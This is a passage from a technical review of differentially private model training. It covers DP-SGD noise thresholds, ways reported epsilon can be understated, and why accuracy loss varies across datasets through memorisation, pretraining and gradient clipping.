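The theorem assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update and the size of every batch. The attacker also knows the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients in each batch, and can calculate the target record's gradient. Subtracting the known gradients leaves only noise in every update except the one that used the target record, if any did. Someone who intercepts messages in federated learning would see only the noisy updates, and a user of the finished model would see even less.

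The threshold comes from how large the noise gets by chance. A record whose gradient has the full clipping length adds 1/σ standard deviations of the noise to one of the M updates. The largest of M pure noise values is typically a little below √(2 ln M) standard deviations. If 1/σ is larger than that, the update containing the record tends to stand out from the others.

| Updates in one pass (M) | Minimum σ | Attacker's advantage below it | Success rate below it |
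|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | At least 0.45 | At least 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | At least 0.46 | At least 73% |

Increasing the number of updates a thousandfold lowers the threshold by less than a third, so a larger dataset relaxes it only slightly. The same threshold applies when batches are random samples, but the guaranteed advantage is about 37% smaller, because random sampling skips a given record in about 37% of passes.

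Ertan and van Dijk measured accuracy with σ exactly at the threshold, after 25 passes through shuffled data. AG News is a set of news articles sorted by topic:

| Dataset and batch size | σ | No clipping or noise | DP-SGD | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |
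| AG News, 128 | 0.27 | 91.4% | 82.6% | 8.8 |

These losses came with almost no formal privacy. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, Ertan and van Dijk calculate that ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. Reaching the threshold is necessary for a good guarantee but far from sufficient. The theorem alone shows only that, below the threshold, ε must be at least about 1.

The losses are also weak evidence of how much accuracy is unavoidably lost to noise. Ertan and van Dijk chose most of their settings without noise and were not aiming for the best accuracy. De and colleagues used a σ of about 3, nearly seven times the threshold for their batches of 4,096, and still reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Because their batches were so large, the noise in the average gradient was about a third as large as in the run that reached 43.4%. Successful DP-SGD training usually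 has a σ well above 0.3, so the theorem mostly excludes settings that privacy accounting would already rule out.

### When the reported ε is too low

A paper can also report a smaller ε than its training achieved, which makes privacy look cheaper than it was. One common cause is shuffling the data while calculating ε as if every batch were a fresh random sample. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the size of this error for one pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶:

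| σ | ε assuming random sampling | True ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling gave almost no more privacy than processing the records in a fixed order, for which ε is 10.997. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass, in batches of fixed size. In the worst case, the totals of batches that contain only other people's records help the attacker work out which batch holds the target. Random sampling prevents this because each record's inclusion in each batch is independent of the others.

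The error affects accuracy as well as privacy. If shuffling gave no benefit, reducing ε to 1.96 would require a σ of about 2.3, more than four times the noise the researchers would have used. At σ = 1.3, the true ε is more than eight times the reported one but still small.

Training usually makes many passes over the data, and Chua, Kumar and colleagues found substantial gaps in that case too in *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024). They also developed a way to draw truly random batches from large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. Shuffling has remained common because it is faster and fits existing software (*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, 2024). Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that anyone who shuffles also report the ε calculated without any benefit from sampling.

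The other common cause is tuning on private data but reporting only the ε of the final run, as in De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The choice of settings depends on the results of earlier runs, which depend on the private records. One unusual patient's record could change which of two learning rates is chosen.

Suppose a team makes 20 tuning runs with Gaussian-like noise, each with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Publishing all 20 models would give a total ε of about 5.4 at the same δ. Publishing only the best one reveals less, but the guarantee for a single run doesn't cover the choice of which model to publish. The team could avoid the problem by tuning on similar public data, or include the tuning runs in the total and accept more noise in each.

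Ponomareva and colleagues ask researchers to state whether ε covers tuning, what counts as a record, and whether the privacy accountant's assumptions match how the model was trained. Pelikan and colleagues disclosed that their ε for speech assumed a much larger population. Readers can adjust for an assumption like this, or for 50 tuning runs, only if the paper discloses it.

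## Why the loss differs from one dataset to another

DP lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a point on next-word prediction and by about 44 points on ImageNet. The table shows results from the main cases. The counts for CelebA, FairFace and Parkinson's disease include test data.

| Data and training | Records or users | Unit of privacy | ε | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | Image | 8 | 98.30% | 97% |
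| Fashion-MNIST, federated | 6,000 | Client | 1.01 | 86.98% | 72.72% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 50,000 | Image | 8 | Over 95% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 1.28 million | Image | 8 | About 76% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, public pretraining | 1.28 million | Image | 8 | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| EyePACS retinas, public pretraining | 35,126 | Image | 8 | 83.61% AUC | 80.78% AUC |
| CheXpert X-rays, public pretraining | 224,316 | Image | 8 | 87.62% AUC | 82.62% AUC |
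| CelebA, 40 attributes | 202,599 | Image | 8 | 90.30% | 87.52% |
| FairFace, private synthetic faces | 108,501 | Image | 10 | 59.3% | 34.4% |
| Speech disorders | 1,979 | Speaker | 7.51 | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| Parkinson's disease from speech | 100 | Speaker | 7.42 | 81.8% | 69.5% |
| Common Voice speech recognition | 34,753 | Speaker | 7.2, if 70 million took part | 19.1% WER | 20.4% WER |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 763,430 | User | 4.6 | 17.62% | 17.49% |
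| VaultGemma, factual questions | 13 billion | Text sequence | 2 | 39.75% | 11.24% |

Only a few of these rows are comparable. EyePACS and CheXpert share a network, a pretraining set, a metric and an ε. The two speech diagnosis tasks share a type of network and have almost the same ε. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from scratch share an ε and most of the training method, though not the network. The other rows differ in too many ways for us to learn much about the data from their losses.

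In the comparable rows, smaller datasets do not always lose more. The Parkinson's data, with about a twentieth as many speakers as the other speech data, did lose three times as many points. But CheXpert has six times as many images as EyePACS and lost more, and ImageNet has 25 times as many as CIFAR-10 and lost about three times as much.

### The same method on different datasets

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DPMLBench*, ran twelve private training algorithms on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and used the same four types of network throughout. These are the results for ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 4 with two of the networks:

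| Network | MNIST, no DP | MNIST, ε = 4 | Loss (points) | CIFAR-10, no DP | CIFAR-10, ε = 4 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 98.4% | 92.5% | 5.9 | 69.5% | 51.2% | 18.3 |
| ResNet | 99.1% | 94.6% | 4.5 | 66.6% | 50.4% | 16.1 |

Accuracy fell by at least three times as many points on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, although both datasets have ten classes and similar numbers of images. At ε = 1, the three-layer network reached 78% accuracy on MNIST but only 11% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing.

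The private accuracies in this table are reconstructed from figures that Wei and colleagues label as relative losses. Their CIFAR-10 figures match 100 minus the accuracies they give elsewhere, so the table treats all the figures as error rates. Wei and colleagues also conclude that nearly half of the private models lost more than 30% on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 100. If those losses are also error rates, they include the errors the networks made without DP, which were already about 30% or more for two of the four networks.

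A fixed method can also favour one dataset over another. Wei and colleagues used a clipping length of 4 for most algorithms on every dataset. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which studies how groups of people can influence a privately trained model, shows how much this choice can matter. It reports accuracy on four datasets with three clipping lengths each:

| Dataset | No DP | ε = 15, best clipping | ε = 1, best clipping | ε = 1, longest clipping |
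|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 73% | 57% | 29% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 83% | 83% | 74% |

At ε = 1, a clipping length of about 4 gave 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a loss of 42 points, while a length of 0.44 reduced the loss to 29. On MNIST, a length of 3.39 was as good as any. A benchmark that fixed the length near 4 would therefore exaggerate the difference in loss between the two datasets, though the difference is still large when each dataset has its best length.

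In the résumé experiment, accuracy was ten points below the non-private score at every ε from 15 to 1, so the amount of noise made no difference. The loss may have come from clipping or other settings, or the model may have predicted "no" for most labels, as seems to have happened with rare attributes in CelebA. A flat curve can mean that a task tolerates noise, or that the model had learned too little for more noise to lower its accuracy.

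The same ambiguity affects a federated comparison in *The OARF Benchmark Suite* (2020), where Hu, Li and colleagues trained one model to classify CIFAR-10 images and another to judge whether film reviews were positive. Without DP, accuracy was 89.30% on the images and 86.34% on the reviews. When they reduced ε from 16 to 0.5, image accuracy fell from 80.42% to 58.00%, while review accuracy hardly changed.

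It would be easy to conclude that text tolerates noise better than images, but the two tasks differed in almost everything else:

| | Images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 5 | 2 |
| Average training examples per party | 10,000 | About 54,000 |
| Classes | 10 | 2 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Two-layer LSTM, which reads words in order |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | Adam |

Each party's training had its own privacy guarantee, so the reviews benefited greatly from having local datasets five times larger. The review task was also easier because it had two possible answers instead of ten.

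The image scores are surprisingly high. De and colleagues reached only 56.8% at ε = 1, even with all 50,000 images in one place and a much more careful training method. Hu, Li and colleagues report a slightly higher score at half that ε, with the images split five ways. Their ε may therefore not represent the same protection as De and colleagues' ε, although this alone would not explain why the two tasks responded so differently.

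### Records, parameters and the convex bound

For convex problems, theory predicts how the loss depends on the size of the dataset and the model. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) considers a model with p parameters and n training records. Each record's error is a convex function of the parameters, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The paper fixes the scale by assuming that moving the parameters a distance of 1 changes any record's error by at most 1, and that the search region is 1 unit across.

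They proved that the best private algorithm has an average training error above the minimum of about

$$\frac{\sqrt p}{\varepsilon n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Their paper states the bound for the total error over all records, which is n times as large. They also proved a matching lower limit, so no private algorithm can do better on every dataset. With δ = 0, the √p becomes p.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records and trains a model with 100 parameters at ε = 1. The bound is √100/10,000 = 0.001. With a million parameters it is 0.1, a hundred times higher, and the hospital would need a million records to bring it back to 0.001. The ratios between these numbers are more informative than the numbers themselves, which leave out constants and are on the scale of the error function, so 0.1 does not mean a loss of ten percentage points of accuracy.

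Extra data helps even more when the error function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. The average excess error is then about p/(εn)², so doubling the number of records divides it by four.

Deep networks often do much better than the √p factor in the bound suggests. GPT-2 large should have about 24 times the excess error of the 2017 keyboard model at the same n and ε, but it lost only about 4% of its score when fine-tuned at ε = 3. There are two likely reasons.

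One reason the loss varies is that the lower limit describes the hardest datasets. Bassily and colleagues built theirs from the problem of estimating the averages of p separate attributes, where every parameter carries its own information and noise in any of them reduces accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, by contrast, a typical layer's gradient lay mostly in about six directions. The number of directions that matter is called the effective dimension. If it is only 100 out of a million, the relevant square root may be closer to 10 than to 1,000.

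The other reason the loss differs is pretraining. The bound is proportional to the width of the region that private training searches. Pretraining on public data can place a model close to a good solution, so private training can search a narrower region. If the region is a tenth as wide, the bound falls tenfold.

Neither reason is a guarantee, because training a neural network is a non-convex problem. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (Demelius, Kern and Trügler, 2023) lists non-convexity, the number of dimensions and the number of training steps as the three main difficulties of private deep learning.

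### Large networks on an easy dataset

The number of parameters can still matter. The largest network in *DPMLBench*, a VGG with 128.8 million parameters, scored about 9% on MNIST with DP-SGD at ε = 4, which is no better than guessing. MNIST is an easy dataset and the network reached 98.7% on it without DP, so the failure came from the network and how it was trained.

One of the twelve algorithms, RGP, replaces the gradient of each large weight matrix with those of two much smaller matrices, and so adds noise to far fewer numbers. With RGP, the same VGG reached about 93% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1, compared with 11% for DP-SGD. At ε = 1,000, with almost no noise, RGP did worse than DP-SGD, reaching about 46% on CIFAR-10 compared with 65%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the smaller matrices lose useful information, which matters more once noise is no longer the main problem.

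The number of parameters does not predict accuracy well for the other networks. InceptionNet has about 12 times as many parameters as the three-layer network, but the two scored almost the same on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. InceptionNet and ResNet had group normalisation, while the VGG and the three-layer network did not, so its absence may explain part of the VGG's failure.

### Features from public data

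Pretraining can explain why CheXpert lost more than EyePACS despite having more images. Without DP, pretraining helped greatly on EyePACS and hardly at all on CheXpert. Much of what the EyePACS network could do therefore came from public photographs, which DP did not affect. The CheXpert network could have learned nearly everything it needed from the private X-rays, so clipping and noise could affect more of its performance.

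A small loss can thus mean that public features suit the task, or that the private data added little. The non-private score helps to distinguish the two. The pretrained ImageNet network had a very high non-private score, so its public features suited the task. The EyePACS network had a much lower one, and a better network might have lost more.

When public features fit the private data poorly, the mismatch reduces accuracy more with DP than without it. On VinDr-CXR, pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs helped far more with DP than without it. Both networks had the same private data and number of parameters, so n and p can't explain the difference, though the X-ray network had other advantages too.

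### Rare examples and memorisation

A set of bird photographs contains many smaller groups, such as gulls in flight or owls among leaves. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model must memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy on such data.

Feldman defines how far a model memorises the label of example i as

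$$\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i].$$

An ordinary seven in MNIST scores close to 0 because a model can learn to classify it correctly from the other sevens, while a photograph unlike anything else in its dataset can score close to 1.

Suppose that only one training photograph comes from a particular group. Memorising its label helps if the group is common enough to appear again in new data, but is useless if the photograph is an outlier unlike anything in new data. One photograph isn't enough to tell which is true, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise the label in both cases. For the same reason, the most accurate strategy can require memorising some wrong labels.

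The cost of not doing so is

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times\text{(one-off examples the model gets wrong)},$$

where τ₁ is the average frequency, in new data, of a group that appeared exactly once in training. In one of Feldman's examples, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 possible groups, and the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the training examples are one-offs. A model that guesses their labels among ten classes gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about seven percentage points of error.

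DP limits memorisation because one record can't change the model's behaviour much. If a one-off's label could equally well be any of K classes, a private model gets it right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K}+\delta.$$

With ten classes this is about 27% at ε = 1 and 60% at ε ≈ 1.8. Feldman calculates what the second of these limits costs for three ten-class datasets:

| Groups | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Minimum extra error at ε ≈ 1.8 (points) |
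|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 |

Having a fifth as many examples lowers accuracy about as much as having five times as many groups, so the number of examples per group matters more than the total. ImageNet has more images than CIFAR-10, but they are spread across far more groups, which helps explain how it can lose more accuracy.

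The theory explains less about most of the results in the first table. Above ε ≈ 2.3, the limit for ten classes exceeds 100%, and at ε = 8 the definition of DP rules out almost none of this memorisation. DP-SGD usually memorises much less than its ε allows, because clipping and noise suppress rare examples, as they did with the rare eights in MNIST. The accuracy lost on rare examples at ε = 8 is therefore mostly due to the algorithm, and a better algorithm could recover some of it.

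### Evidence for the long-tail argument

If the argument is right, private models should fail mainly on unusual examples. Feldman cites experiments in which Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot found the strictest privacy level at which a model still classified each image correctly. The images classified correctly only at the weakest privacy levels were outliers or unusual examples of their class, such as oddly written threes. Ranking the images by privacy level also agreed well with people's judgements of how typical they were.

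Feldman also cites results from applying the same method to two digit-recognition datasets. With differential privacy, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN. Both datasets have the same ten classes, but SVHN's house numbers vary in colour, lettering and background, so its images of the same digit are much less alike. The two private models may have had different privacy budgets, so the results don't measure the effect of similarity precisely.

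Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory more directly, without DP, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They estimated how much each training example affected a model's predictions on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found many pairs in which removing one memorised training image sharply lowered accuracy on a similar-looking test image. Removing the memorised examples together also reduced overall accuracy significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites the results as further support.

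*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising an example can help a model handle new combinations of rare features, as well as other examples from the same group. If so, Feldman's calculation leaves out part of the accuracy loss.

However, according to the survey, the theory may not apply well to typical datasets, and memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) adds that not every memorised example significantly affects results on test data. A model that cannot memorise a mislabelled photograph loses no accuracy if no similar photograph appears later.

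The theory also treats the groups as fixed, although Feldman notes that they depend on how the algorithm represents the data. A network trained from scratch may represent a bird seen from above and one seen from the side as two unrelated groups, while a pretrained network may represent them as one, which leaves fewer one-off examples to memorise. This would explain why good public features help most when the private dataset is small and varied.

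### Can memorisation predict the loss?

Feldman proves that the average memorisation score almost equals the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. An organisation could therefore measure that gap in an ordinary model before deciding whether to use DP. A large gap would be a warning that the model relies on individual records.

*DPMLBench* allows a rough test of this idea, because membership attacks also tend to succeed when a model memorises. Against the four networks trained without DP, the black-box attack had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.51 on MNIST, 0.52 to 0.64 on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and 0.71 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10. Private training did worst on CIFAR-10, where leakage was greatest, and best on MNIST, where there was almost none.

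This doesn't work for comparing networks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack did better against the three-layer network (0.78) than against InceptionNet (0.71), but at ε = 8 the three-layer network lost 11 points and InceptionNet lost 26. The gap can also come from memorised outliers that don't help with new data. It is a warning sign that takes little compute, but a short private training run would be a better guide to the size of the loss.

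### Uneven gradients

Clipping changes the average gradient most when a few examples have much longer gradients than the rest. To see how much accuracy this costs, Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with clipping but no noise:

| Network | No clipping or noise | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 69.22% | 57.96% | 58.20% |
| ResNet | 69.70% | 57.42% | 53.80% |
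| InceptionNet | 83.68% | 72.80% | 58.00% |
| VGG | 71.36% | 67.72% | 10.36% |

Clipping alone accounts for the entire loss in the three-layer network but for less than four points of the VGG's 61-point loss, and noise causes the rest. The balance between clipping and noise therefore depends heavily on the network, even on the same dataset. The figures are approximate, since ResNet scored 65.90% at ε = 1,000, more than eight points higher than with no noise. That difference must come from the settings or from random variation between runs.

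In the experiments of *Crowding Out The Noise*, the amount of variation in gradient length did not predict which datasets lost the most accuracy. Early in non-private training, the 75th percentile of gradient length was 50 times the 25th on CIFAR-10 and 42 times on MNIST. At ε = 1, however, CIFAR-10 lost 29 points of accuracy and MNIST lost five. For résumés the ratio was only about four, yet accuracy fell by ten points.

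One possible reason is that the effect of clipping depends on the directions of the gradients as well as their lengths. If the long gradients on MNIST mostly point in similar directions, clipping shortens the average gradient without changing its direction much, and a higher learning rate can compensate. If they point in many directions, as they would for a varied set of rare examples, clipping removes information that the other examples can't replace. The percentiles measure only length, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

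### The number of classes and the score for guessing

Datasets with more classes usually have fewer examples per class, as CIFAR-100 does, so a larger loss on them may not be due to the number of classes itself. In *Not one but many Tradeoffs*, Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020) used artificial data to separate the complexity of a dataset from its other properties. They concluded that the number of classes was unlikely to affect the ε at which accuracy or privacy changes fastest. This finding does not show whether the number of classes affects the size of the accuracy loss.

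The number of classes also affects how large a loss looks, because it determines the accuracy of guessing. A model can lose at most 50 points before it does no better than guessing if there are two equally common classes, and 90 if there are ten. Class imbalance raises the accuracy of guessing further, as with baldness in CelebA.

Dividing the loss by the non-private model's advantage over guessing corrects for this, and can reverse a ranking. When Mokhtari and colleagues trained the same network from scratch at ε = 8, CheXpert lost 8.6 points of AUC and EyePACS lost 4.3. But without privacy, the EyePACS network was only 12 points better than guessing, so it lost 36% of its advantage, compared with 23% for CheXpert. EyePACS is the smaller dataset, so its larger relative loss is what the convex bound would suggest. With pretraining, CheXpert lost more even by this measure, at 13% compared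 with 8% for EyePACS.
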